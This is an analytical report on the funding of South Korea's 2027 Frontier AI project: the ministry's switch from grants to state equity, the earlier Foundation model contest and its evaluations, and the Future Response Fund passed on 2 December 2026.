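# State equity and private capital as the funding model for South Korea's frontier AI project

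## What South Korea has announced

South Korea's frontier AI project (the Frontier project) is a government programme, due to start in 2027, to build an AI model that comes close to the best in the world. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) runs it. The ministry intends to invest about 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) in exchange for shares, and will require private investors to invest alongside it. Its earlier AI programmes gave developers money, data or the use of chips without the state taking any ownership in return.

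The National Assembly approved the budget on 2 December 2026. Most other details are still undecided, including which company will get the money and whether that company exists yet. The Assembly approved the sum before the plan for spending it was ready, which probably explains much of the confusion in the Korean press.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier in December may no longer count by the following summer. Developers train these models on thousands of connected graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The text, code and other material that a model learns from is split into tokens, which are each about the length of a short word or part of one.

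Korean public finance has separate names for the ways the state can fund such work. A grant (*chulyeon*) is money for a stated purpose, and the state receives no shares in return. A subsidy (*bojo*) is similar for the recipient, but it covers part of the cost of a particular activity that the state wants to encourage. A loan (*yungja*) must be repaid regardless of how well the model performs. An equity investment (*chulja*) buys shares or a similar ownership interest, which gains value if the company prospers, though the state can lose its whole investment if the company fails.

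The money for the Frontier project is to come from the Future Response Fund, a new public fund. KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026) describes the fund as saving surplus tax revenue from the semiconductor boom for long-term investment. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the draft law behind the fund allowed all four kinds of payment. The ministry could therefore have used the fund for grants, but it chose equity.

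A special purpose company, or SPC, is a company that several investors set up for one project. Each investor holds shares in it, and the project's assets and debts are kept separate from the investors' other businesses. Matching is the condition that private investors put in money corresponding to the state's contribution. The two amounts need not be equal, and officials have given no ratio.

### From the September budget to the December vote

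The 2027 budget proposal, which the cabinet approved on 1 September, first outlined the project. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reported an AI budget of 9.42 trillion won for the science ministry, 84.3% more than in 2026. Of this, 5.59 trillion won was for top-tier models and related technology, mostly chips and data. This first report did not mention equity. A week later, on 8 September, 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported an equity investment of 4.7 trillion won, to be paid through the new fund. The same evening, The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) gave the same sum and cited an official who said the exact details were still undecided.

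The fullest explanation so far came from Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, who briefed reporters in Seoul on 2 October 2026. Newspapers reported the briefing on 5 October. *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진* (이, 2026) records his answers to questions, in which he traced the plan to April, when the US company Anthropic unveiled its model Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry then began to ask whether its existing contest for Korean developers, the Foundation model project (*Dokpamo* in Korean), was on the right path. Officials consulted companies and experts until mid-June. By Ryu's account, they agreed that the competition had moved to a different level and that the existing contest was too small to respond to it.

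Reporters at the briefing repeatedly asked whether the Frontier project would absorb the Foundation model project, and the answers did not settle the question. That night the ministry issued a further statement saying that the Foundation model project would run to its planned end, with two finalists chosen in February 2027, and that the Frontier project was new and separate, though the two would have links. According to *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026), this means the ministry will hold a new competition for the Frontier money, and the two finalists will not receive it automatically.

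Ryu also said the ministry would call for applicants as soon as the Assembly approved the budget in December, pick the recipient as early as February 2027 and have development begin promptly after that. He did not name a month for the start, but March would fit if the February date holds.

That date looks tight because the state is buying shares, which requires a financial review by the Korea Development Bank (KDB), a state-owned policy bank. Ryu said the review would take considerable time (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry also wants to weigh the results of the Foundation model project's last evaluation, which it expects to finish around the middle of February. If the bank has to wait for those results, it will have about two weeks for its review. An expert who had judged the older contest told 이 that the timing is also a problem for the companies in that contest,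 because the new call opens in December, two months before the contest ends, when they can hardly know where they stand.

박 (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* that the ministry's budget passed at 29.73 trillion won, slightly above the proposal, and that the AI total stayed at 9.4 trillion won.

Neither of the two documents that applicants are waiting for seems to have appeared by 5 December. One is an outline of the application criteria, which the ministry had planned to publish in October (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). On 14 October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that the criteria and the method of support were still undecided. On 23 October, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary audit that the ministry was still discussing whether to use an SPC or invest in some other way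 (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). At the same hearing, Park Jeong-ha, a People Power Party lawmaker, spoke of a project worth 16 trillion won in total, which would mean more private money than public. The press has not reported an outline since.

The October promise may never have been realistic. Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said at Ryu's briefing that the ministry could not announce the contents until the budget was final.

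The other document is the call itself, which does not appear to have been published yet. It is not late, since the Assembly voted only on 2 December. The day after the vote, 김 (2026) reported reactions from industry and universities at some length in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* but did not mention a call. The ministry may have posted a notice that the press missed, but that seems unlikely with this much money at stake.

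### What the 4.7 trillion won is for

The September proposal contained three items that belong to the project:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of the class of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI chips
- 800 billion won for high-quality training data, about one trillion tokens of it
- 25 billion won for a programme to develop generative AI talent

They add up to 4.675 trillion won. Chips take 82% of that, data 17%, and people about half of one per cent.

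Some reports give 4.7 trillion won and others 4.6 trillion, probably because some rounded the total and others cut off the remaining digits. This explanation does not fit perfectly, because in the December figures that 박 reported, the ministry put chips, data and talent together at 4.6 trillion won but rounded a budget line of 795.6 billion up to 800 billion. Cuts by the Assembly are unlikely to explain the lower figure, since Park was already using it at an audit session on 6 October, eight weeks before the vote, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. The difference is about 2% of the total and matters little.

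According to the October accounts, effectively all of the money is equity. 안 describes an equity budget of about 4.7 trillion won, and Nam writes that the government earmarked the whole amount for equity "rather than just providing support", then lists the GPUs and the data as parts of that investment. It is less certain that the talent money is equity, because the September items are not labelled as equity or grants, and buying shares would be an unusual way to fund a training programme. However, the talent money is too small to change the overall equity share much.

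Officials have not said whether the state would pay for its shares with cash or equipment. An equity investor normally pays cash into a company, which then buys what it needs, but the ministry's budget is a list of purchases, including chips and data. The ministry could pay in cash on condition that the company spends it on those items, or it could buy the chips itself and hand them over in exchange for shares. The second route would raise the question of what the chips are worth on the day they change hands.

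The ministry seems to have calculated the GPU item by multiplying the price of a rack, the cabinet-sized unit that houses the chips, by the number of racks. The government budgeted 27.5 billion won per rack, according to mt.co.kr's *[Exclusive] Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026). At that price, 140 racks cost exactly 3.85 trillion won. Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, so 140 racks would hold 10,080, close to the advertised 10,000. If the ministry did reach its figure this way, the item leaves no room for a price rise, and the price has been rising. It is also unclear what would fund buildings, electricity and engineers' salaries. The private investors' half (if it is a half) is the obvious candidate. The state's money would then go mostly to hardware that ages quickly, and the private money mostly to running costs.

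### How good the model has to be

Ryu told the October briefing that competing on equal terms with US companies that have enormous capital would be an unrealistic target for Korea. He thinks the country can aim for a model close to China's top open models, which their developers publish for others to download and run, if the state invests about 5 trillion won (he rounds up) and private investors put in a corresponding amount. He thinks such a model could already solve a great many problems.

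This aim is more modest, and perhaps more honest, than the ministry's label for the project, which describes a top-tier global model, and than early reports of a model on a par with the world's frontier. The older Foundation model project aims for at least 95% of the performance of leading global models from the preceding six months. Ryu called such a percentage vague and said the ministry was working out a concrete target with experts. According to 안's report, part of their task is to find a level at which the public would agree that the money was well spent.

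The goal is hard to test for now, because China's best open models change every few months and Ryu did not specify a model, a set of tests or a date for the comparison. A Korean model released in 2028 could match the best Chinese models of early 2027 and still be well behind the current ones. An investor would want the target defined before investing, because it determines how much computing power the company needs and what it could charge for its model.

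Anyone can download China's open models without paying for their development, so merely matching that benchmark would not by itself justify spending 4.7 trillion won on a Korean model. The ministry justifies the cost by the control South Korea would have over its own model. Ryu described the model as an asset for national security and strategy, and Bae has argued that South Korea risks becoming subordinate to other countries without a frontier model of its own. This is a reasonable argument for public spending but a weaker one for private investment, because investors cannot easily earn a return on national independence and would have to believe that customers will pay for a Korean model when a comparable Chinese one is free.

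### Where things stand on 5 December 2026

| Matter | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2027 | Decided | The Assembly voted it on 2 December; chips, data and talent come to about 4.7 trillion won |
| Relation to the Foundation model project | Decided | A separate project with its own competition |
| Form of the public money | Decided in principle | Equity; the ministry has published no terms |
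| Private money | Proposed | A "corresponding" amount, with no ratio |
| Timetable | Proposed | Call in December, selection in February 2027 at the earliest, a prompt start after that |
| Performance goal | Proposed | Close to China's top open models; no tests or date yet |
| Company form | Undecided | An SPC is one option |
| Selection criteria | Undecided | These include any advantage for the two Foundation model finalists |
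| Foreign investors | Undecided | Ryu said in October that serious review had not begun |

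## How Korea supported AI developers before

The Foundation model project is the best guide to how South Korea funded AI models before it turned to equity. The science ministry opened the project in June 2025, and it is still running. The ministry lends chips to several competing teams, buys data for them, tests their models about every six months and drops the weakest.

### The procedure

The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* sets out the terms of the first call. Together with what the ministry did afterwards, they give a procedure of six steps:

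1. The National Assembly votes the money. A supplementary budget for 2025 included 157.6 billion won to rent GPUs from private owners until mid-2026.
2. The ministry and three of its agencies publish a call for teams. The first call opened on 20 June 2025 and closed on 21 July.
3. The ministry chooses the teams. It named five in early August.
4. It lends them chips, gives them data and pays part of the cost of researchers they recruit from abroad.
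5. After about six months, it tests the models, asks experts and users to judge them, and eliminates one or more teams.
6. The survivors receive another round of support, with more chips if the budget allows.

The first selection came just over six weeks after the call opened. Grants can be awarded that quickly because nobody has to agree on a company's value, negotiate shareholders' rights or plan how the state will sell its stake. The ministry could also stop after any round and lose only the money spent on that round.

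Applicants had to be mainly Korean companies and institutions, and each team had to include university students. Otherwise, teams could propose their own technical strategy. The five winners were LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, Naver Cloud (part of the company behind Korea's main search engine) and NC AI, which grew out of a games company.

### From five teams to two

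The ministry planned to eliminate one team at a time. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*, the 2025 plan was to keep four teams in the first half of 2026, three in the second half and two in 2027. But on 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated both Naver Cloud and NC AI in the first evaluation, as Digital Today reported, which left three teams instead of the planned four.

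Eight days later the ministry invited applications for the empty place. Two startups applied, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, and Motif won by a narrow points margin, according to Digital Today. Because the other teams had started half a year earlier, the ministry gave Motif until the end of July to develop its model, a month longer than the others. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif as well.

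The ministry will choose two finalists from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage in February 2027, according to its October statement. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, writes that the ministry had planned to choose them by the end of 2026, but the February date is correct because the third development period runs until the end of January. 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, had already reported in August that the choice would come early in the new year.

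### What a team received

Chips were by far the most valuable part of the support. In the first stage, a team could have either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Renting them cost about 31 billion won per team for the second half of 2025.

Only three of the five teams received chips rented by the ministry. The other two, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, had won a separate tender to supply the chips. The ministry paid them rent for machines that their rivals used, and barred them from borrowing chips while they were suppliers. SK Telecom was not due to receive chips until the third stage.

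| Stage | Teams | Chips lent | Value of the chips | Money for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, August 2025 to January 2026 | Five | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s each for LG, Upstage and NC AI | About 31 billion won a team | 10 billion won shared; 2.8 billion for each team's own data |
| Second, to August 2026 | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif | LG 512 B200s; Upstage 512 H100s; Motif 768 B200s | Roughly 30 to 47 billion won for Motif (estimate) | 10 billion won shared; 1.75 billion for Motif's own data |
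| Third, September 2026 to January 2027 | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | About 1,000 each | About 40 billion won a team | A further call for shared data |
| Fourth, from February 2027 | Two finalists | Support to continue | Not yet set | Not yet set |

The figure for second-stage chips comes from Digital Today, and the third-stage value comes from 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The estimate for Motif applies the first-stage and third-stage rental prices to its 768 chips, assuming Motif kept them for six months. The two prices are far apart, probably because rents changed and the ministry's round numbers cover different chip models.

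The teams shared a single pool of data. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) describes datasets worth about 10 billion won in total, including material from the National Archives, Statistics Korea and the patent office, plus another 20 billion won of broadcast video. The first reports of the call suggested that each team would get up to 10 billion won a year for data that the teams buy jointly, but counting the 10 billion once per team would overstate the state's spending several times over.

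Some of this money buys training data. In April 2026, 과학기술정보통신부's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트」 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(1차) 재공고* (2026), the science ministry's call for data suppliers, offered 1.35 billion won for at least 135,000 questions from professional licensing exams and 1 billion won for at least 20,000 harder reasoning problems. Each question had to come with its answer and a worked explanation. The licence lasts until the end of 2027, but models already trained on the data may permanently retain what they learned from it. If the Frontier project starts in March 2027, anyone reusing these datasets in it would have less than a year left on the licence.

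Help with recruitment mattered less, and only Upstage asked for it. The state offered to match up to 2 billion won a year of what a team spent on salaries and research costs for researchers it brought from abroad, and to continue until 2027 even if the team left the contest.

Chip rental up to January 2027 will total about 280 billion won if the ministry spent its entire first rental budget and the third stage costs the 120 billion it expects. That is about 6% of the Frontier project's funding. The comparison slightly overstates the older project's support, because rented chips go back to their owners, while the new budget is meant to buy chips outright.

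### What a team owed

Each team had to contribute its own resources. The state's share of the costs depended on the company's size and how openly it would release its model, presumably so that smaller or more open companies paid less.

Under the ministry's call for data suppliers, a neighbouring part of the same project, the state pays at most 75% of the costs of a small or medium-sized company, 70% for a mid-sized company and 50% for a large or state-owned one. The company must pay 10%, 13% or 15% of its own share in cash, rising with size, and can contribute the rest in kind, for example as software or data it already owns. A large company with a 10-billion-won project would therefore get up to 5 billion won from the state and need at least 750 million won in cash. It is unclear whether the model teams had the same percentages, since theirs also depended on openness.

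The call loosely required open release. It described the models as "open source-oriented", and applicants had to explain how they would contribute to the country, for example by widening public access to AI or helping companies and public bodies adopt it. The ministry scored these plans when it chose the teams.

Use by public bodies seems to have been more of a reward for the developers than a duty. The ministry gave the teams the title "K-AI company" and said it would support the use of their models in the public sector, which a developer would normally welcome. The reported terms do not give public bodies a right to use the models for free, beyond what an open release gives everyone.

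The teams also had to undergo the evaluations, which were stricter than most grant reporting because a team that failed lost its chips. The rules for data suppliers resemble ordinary public accounting. Suppliers report weekly or fortnightly and again each month, keep the money in a separate account, and file final accounts within 30 days of the project's end. An outside accounting firm checks the spending. The state takes back its share of any money that a supplier leaves unspent or spends improperly.

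### Who owned the models, and what the state could claim

The National R&D Innovation Act, which took effect in 2021, sets Korea's general rules for research grants. In principle, the institution that carries out the research owns the results, with exceptions for matters such as national security. A company that earns money from the results pays the state a royalty, which is the closest the grant system comes to an investor's return.

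The Act's enforcement decree originally set that royalty at 5% for a small or medium-sized company, 10% for a mid-sized one and 20% for a large one. These rates applied to licence income, or to the part of the company's own sales that came from the research. The decree also capped the total royalty at 10%, 20% and 40% of the public research money, respectively. The government has since amended the decree, so the current rates may be lower.

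Royalties were capped, whereas a shareholder's gain is not. Under the 2021 figures, a large company with a grant of 40 billion won would have owed the state at most 16 billion, even if its product earned trillions. A company whose product earned nothing would have owed no royalty, and there was no penalty for honest failure. For misconduct, a ministry could recover the money, exclude the offender from state research for up to ten years, and impose a charge of up to five times the public funding.

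How much of this applies to the Foundation model project is less clear, because most of the support never passed through the teams' accounts. The ministry rented chips from two companies and lent them to others, and it paid suppliers for the shared data. The chips came through the National IT Industry Promotion Agency and the data through the National Information Society Agency. ETRI, a state research institute that worked in NC AI's team, describes its support in those terms. A royalty cap based on research money paid to a company makes little sense for chips the company borrowed.

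The Act does apply to part of the project. The call for data suppliers takes its cost-sharing rule from the Act's decree, while most of its accounting rules come from a separate public fund for information and communications. The money that model teams received for their own datasets and the money Upstage received for researchers also look like ordinary research grants. Royalties on those sums are possible, but the sums are small. The state most likely has no royalty claim for the chips, since the reported terms of the 2025 call do not include one.

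Users may still have to pay to borrow chips. *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), a guide to a separate scheme that lends chips to companies, universities and research institutes, has a chapter on what users must pay themselves. Such a charge is a fee for using equipment and gives the state no claim on what the user builds.

The teams almost certainly own their models. This is the default under the Act, and it is consistent with what the ministry told data suppliers, which was that the teams must be free to use their models and everything the models produce commercially. The state received no shares in the teams' companies for its support. If one of the models became a commercial success, the public would benefit through taxes, better services and open access to the model, and perhaps through a small royalty.

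### The August evaluation and the case of Motif

The second evaluation is the best evidence of how the method works because the ministry eventually published every team's scores. The maximum score was 100 points.

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, counted for 40 of the 100 points. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used international score that combines several tests, supplied 25 of these, and a Korean test of seven areas including mathematics, safety and command of Korean supplied 15. Ten outside experts awarded 35 points for technology, results and expected contribution, and also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence from other developers' work. Users awarded the last 25 points. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reports that 49 heads of AI startups gave up to 15 of those points and 185 members of the public up to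 10.

최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the full results:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif lost its place even though its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the international index, the highest of any Korean model according to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*. The other three teams averaged about 35, calculated from the published points. Ryu conceded that Motif's technology was world-class but said evaluators had found its model less usable than the others.

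He also said that no single part of the evaluation had been decisive. This is hard to accept, because without the users' points LG AI Research would have come last and left the contest, with 50.1 against 51.5 for SK Telecom, 51.7 for Motif and 51.8 for Upstage. Ryu was probably right that the public panel did not change the outcome, since Motif would still have come last without it. The 49 startup heads accounted for more than half of Motif's deficit against LG in the user evaluation.

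The decision could still be right, because the ministry wanted models that Korean companies would use, and people who run AI startups are sensible judges of that. The ministry says that it discussed the criteria with the teams several times and that none of them objected to the final version. Some people had also accused a contestant of "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to do well on known tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the accusation did not affect the scores.

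"Usability" had no precise definition. 서 (2026) collected suggestions for the next round in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University said that companies need specific targets in advance to prepare properly and accept the result. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted repeatable measurements, such as a model's response speed and running cost. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a data company, pointed out that users may be judging the interface and the attached tools as much as the model.

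Lee also argued that an international index should count for no more than 20 to 30% of the score, because Korea would otherwise spend its budget on raising its rank on a foreign leaderboard. The index already counted for 25%, so his proposal would have changed little in August. The actual disagreement was about the user scores.

Motif filed an objection. The ministry dismissed it in September and said it would explain its reasons later. The ministry does seem to have learned from the dispute. Ryu said that for the third evaluation, it intends to ask companies to confirm in writing that they understand the criteria.

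### The cost of losing

Publicly losing a grant contest can harm a young company that needs customers and investors. At the August briefing, Ryu declined to give scores for individual items because differences in the scores could be misread and put a company at an unexpected disadvantage. The ministry published the best score for each item two days later and the complete results on 27 August. Motif had asked for the complete results, and the other teams agreed. Motif had finished last, and it presumably thought this would look better if people knew it also had the top benchmark score.

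An industry official told Nam that people had worried from the beginning that eliminated companies would look technically weak. The results give this worry some support. Naver Cloud was eliminated in the first round and the builder of the highest-scoring Korean model in the second, so elimination is rather weak evidence of whether a company can build a good model, but a customer who sees only the headline may not know that.

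Ryu promised Motif no special help beyond the chance to apply for other government programmes. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University argues that if the ministry aims to develop the whole industry, it should be judged by what happens to an eliminated team over the following six months.

### Too little for each, or good value?

The most serious complaint is about scale. The companies and experts the ministry consulted before planning the Frontier project agreed that it needed to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them among competitors. Ryu told Ahn in October that 1,000 chips per team would not be enough.

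The small total number of chips was also part of the problem, along with their division among teams. In the third stage, the three teams have about 3,000 chips between them. Giving all of these to one team would have tripled its computing power, but it would still have had less than a third as many chips as the 10,000 newer ones planned for the Frontier project.

The contest's target also kept rising, because the 95% goal was tied to the latest global models, which improved throughout. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, quoted by Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, said that the competition had advanced Korean technology but that its original goal was becoming harder to reach. The ministry adjusted the tests every six months, but it could not increase the budget by the same factor as its foreign competitors.

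The argument for the contest is that it bought a lot of capability for the money, and Motif is the best example. The company received 768 chips for about half a year, worth perhaps 1% of the Frontier budget, and produced the best Korean score on the international index. Competition may have helped, since a startup from outside the original five got a chance when the ministry had a place to fill. That could not have happened if the ministry had committed everything to one company in 2025. Nam's industry official also credits the project with increasing the number of people who can build such models.

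It is uncertain how much of this the state can take credit for. Motif had developed its own models before it joined. LG presented an earlier model, EXAONE 4.0, in July 2025, before the ministry had chosen any teams. SK Telecom came first in August 2026 without borrowing any of the project's chips. It had planned to train on its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200s, and the ministry was paying it rent as a supplier. The public cost was low partly because the companies spent their own money, which the published figures do not include.

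## Deciding on equity and authorising the public money

The science ministry first planned to run the Frontier project as a continuation of the Foundation model project. Bae told the parliamentary audit on 23 October that the ministry had considered giving the work to the two companies left at the end of the Foundation model contest, as 서 reported. But a company in that contest receives about 1,000 GPUs, whereas the Frontier project would supply 10,000 or more, and the ministry expected people to accuse it of giving too much public money to a few chosen companies. It therefore decided to hold a new competition and to buy shares instead of giving a grant.

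### Does buying shares prevent favouritism?

Bae presented both the switch to equity and the new competition as ways to avoid complaints about who gets the money, but the competition probably helps more. An open call lets companies from outside the old contest apply, whether the winner receives a grant or an investment. If the ministry had bought shares in two companies it had already picked, their rivals would have complained almost as much as they would have about grants, because they would still have faced competitors with ten times as many chips.

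Equity limits how much the winner's owners gain. A grant of 4.7 trillion won could make them richer by nearly the whole amount. If the state instead pays 4.7 trillion won for shares worth that much, the owners gain nothing on the day of the deal, because they now hold a smaller part of a richer company. But if the shares are worth only 3 trillion won, the other shareholders gain 1.7 trillion. The protection therefore depends on the price the state pays, and the ministry has not said how it will set one. Overpayment would also be harder to spot than a grant, because the budget shows what the state paid but not what the shares were worth.

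Equity could make favouritism more tempting later, because a ministry whose project holds shares in a company has a financial interest in that company's sales, which it would not have after giving a grant. The science ministry also helps to decide which Korean models public bodies will use.

The change also did not satisfy Park Jeong-ha, the opposition lawmaker who pursued the subject at the hearings. He put the state's contribution at 5 trillion won and private investors' at 11 trillion, and argued that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could amount to a monopoly privilege for a particular group. Spreading the ownership among more investors does not address his objection to having one very large company at all.

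### The other arguments for equity

Three weeks before Bae gave his reason, Ryu gave a different one. According to 안's account of the October briefing, Ryu said that investment had to move to a completely different scale and that private investors had to match the state's money. Scale alone does not require equity, since the Assembly could have approved a grant of the same size.

The need for private money is a better argument for equity, although Ryu did not state it explicitly. If the state gave the company a grant while private investors bought shares, much of the public money would raise the value of those investors' shares, and the state would own nothing. Investors would presumably prefer that arrangement, but by buying shares alongside them, the state can at least ask for similar terms.

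In 안's record of the briefing and 서's reports of the two hearings, neither Ryu nor Bae argues that equity would let taxpayers share in the profits if the company succeeds. This is the most familiar argument for equity, and it would have been easy to make because the old grant rules capped the state's royalties. They may have wanted to avoid promising a return on a model that will compete with free Chinese ones. Both men describe the model as a strategic asset, which suggests that the ministry mostly wants Korea to have it and would regard a profit as a bonus.

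Equity also suits the fund that will pay for it. Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026) reports that Park Seong-hoon, who led the budget ministry's task force on the fund, told a forum in August that the aim was to direct surplus tax revenue to productive and capital spending. Shares are an asset the fund can keep. But the fund can also give grants, so using it did not require the government to choose equity.

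### Where the money comes from

On 7 July, the presidential office formally announced the Future Response Fund, which is to save surplus tax revenue from the chip boom (Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae Says Future Response Fund Will Be Created* (2026)). An official there later argued that it was irresponsible for a government to spend heavily whenever revenue was high and cut back whenever it was low (Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae* (2026)).

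The Korea Times' *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* distinguishes the fund's two main sources of tax money. Excess revenue is what the state collects above the forecast in the current budget. Additional revenue is a new measure of how far domestic tax receipts exceed their long-term trend, so it can be very large even when the budget forecast was exactly right.

*201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026) puts the fund's final size for 2027 at 201.5 trillion won, up from 162.3 trillion in the September proposal. Of the proposed amount, 158.5 trillion was additional revenue expected in 2027. The government then found that it would also collect 56.2 trillion won more than forecast in 2026. After setting aside 5 trillion to reduce borrowing and 10.8 trillion for local governments, it had up to 40.4 trillion left for the fund, minus some further deductions.

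Some of this money would otherwise have gone to local governments and schools. Korean law ties their grants to domestic tax revenue, so a chip boom automatically increases them. The government's August plan cut that tie for education grants and changed the base for calculating the local share, as described in Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026). This helps explain why regional funding came up repeatedly in a debate nominally about investment in new industries.

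The fund has five accounts. One collects and manages the money, and the other four spend it:

| Account | Spending in 2027 (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Overall account | Manages the fund's money |
| Youth | 6.38 |
| Growth | 13.71 |
| Regions | 9.85 |
| Education and talent | 9.03 |
| Total for projects | 38.97 |

The growth account covers AI, strategic technologies and research. In October, 이 reported the power to use all four kinds of payment, from grants to equity, and that power belongs to this account. If the whole Frontier budget comes from this account, it makes up about a third of the account's spending for the year.

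A further 129.2 trillion won will stay in the fund as a reserve. Park Seong-hoon considers the ability to accumulate money the fund's main advantage over the ordinary budget. He did not deny the opposition's complaint that the fund lacks a clearly defined purpose.

### The law of 2 December

The bill nearly held up the whole budget. On 27 November the Speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, designated it as one of 49 bills linked to the budget, according to Edaily's *조정식 국회의장, 미래대응기금 관련법 등 49건 예산부수법안 지정* (2026). Under the Assembly's rules, such a bill goes to the floor automatically if a committee has not finished reviewing it by the end of November. The ruling Democratic Party could therefore bring the bill to a vote without the committee's agreement, but it still negotiated with the People Power Party, the main opposition.

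The parties' floor leaders met on 1 December without agreeing, then reached a deal the next day, the legal deadline for the budget. 조 (2026), in *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나*, describes a deal that kept the fund but gave the government less freedom in running it. That night the Assembly passed the amended bill by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions, as reported in Edaily's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The 95 votes against suggest that many opposition members accepted the budget deal but not the fund.

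The main dispute was over how much the government could change the fund's spending after the Assembly had approved it. The government asked to be able to change each major item by up to 30%. Korean law generally allows 30% for financial funds but only 20% for project funds, according to Financial News' *162 Trillion-Won Future Response Fund May Escape Parliamentary Control* (2026). A Democratic Party official defended the 30% limit as standard for a financial fund, but said the government should explain whether this fund was one. The final law sets the limit at 20%, as is usual for project funds.

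If the Frontier project's 4.7 trillion won counts as one major item, the government could add or remove up to 20% of it, or 940 billion won, without asking the Assembly. That is more than three times the likely cost of renting chips for the entire Foundation model project up to January 2027. If the item also covers other programmes, the government could move more than that into or out of the Frontier project.

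The other change lets the government use the fund's spare money to repay state bonds, and exempts those repayments from the 20% limit. This gave the opposition part of what it wanted, since it had argued that debt should come first, but the change does not require the government to repay anything.

Neither change affects the power to buy shares. *미래대응기금법 국회 본회의 통과...자체 변경 범위 축소·국채 상환 근거 마련* (송, 2026) names the same two amendments, so the provision 이 described in October has probably survived. The reports of the vote do not mention where dividends, or proceeds from an eventual sale of the shares, would go. Returning them to the fund would be the natural arrangement, and a future government could then invest them again. Paying them into the general budget would give the Assembly more say over their use.

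### Four approvals

The money has to pass through four sets of hands before it reaches a company:

1. The science ministry asks for it. Ministries send their requests for the following year to the budget authorities by the end of May, and Park Jeong-ha said this one went in on 29 May.
2. The Ministry of Planning and Budget decides what to include in the government's proposal. The cabinet approved the proposal on 1 September.
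3. The National Assembly votes. It approved the budget and the fund law on 2 December, and the project needed both, because one set the amount and the other created the fund that will pay it.
4. The Korea Development Bank carries out a financial review of the investment.

The first three approvals also apply to a large grant. The bank's review is new and has not happened yet because there is no company to review. Ryu warned in October that the review would be slow but did not say what the bank would test.

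A bank reviewing a share purchase would normally want to know what the company is worth, whether its business plan is credible, whether it has enough money to finish the work and how the investor could exit. All four look hard to establish here. The company may be new and have no sales. Its largest assets may be chips that lose value quickly, and at least half of its money depends on private investors who have not committed.

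The outcome will depend largely on how strictly the bank applies such tests. A commercial lender might well turn the project down, because the model's nearest competitors are free to download. If the bank treats the investment as public policy, it may only check that the price and the contract are reasonable. That check would still be useful, because the price determines whether the state is investing or making a disguised gift. It is also unclear from Ryu's remarks whether a bad review would stop the investment or only change its terms.

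The Assembly voted for the money without knowing which company would get it, what share the state would receive or what rights would come with the shares. The ministry would not announce the terms before the budget was final, so lawmakers could not see them before voting. Lawmakers also vote for grants before anyone has chosen the recipients, but a grant leaves less to negotiate. Here the terms determine what the public gets for 4.7 trillion won, and nobody has announced a further vote on them.

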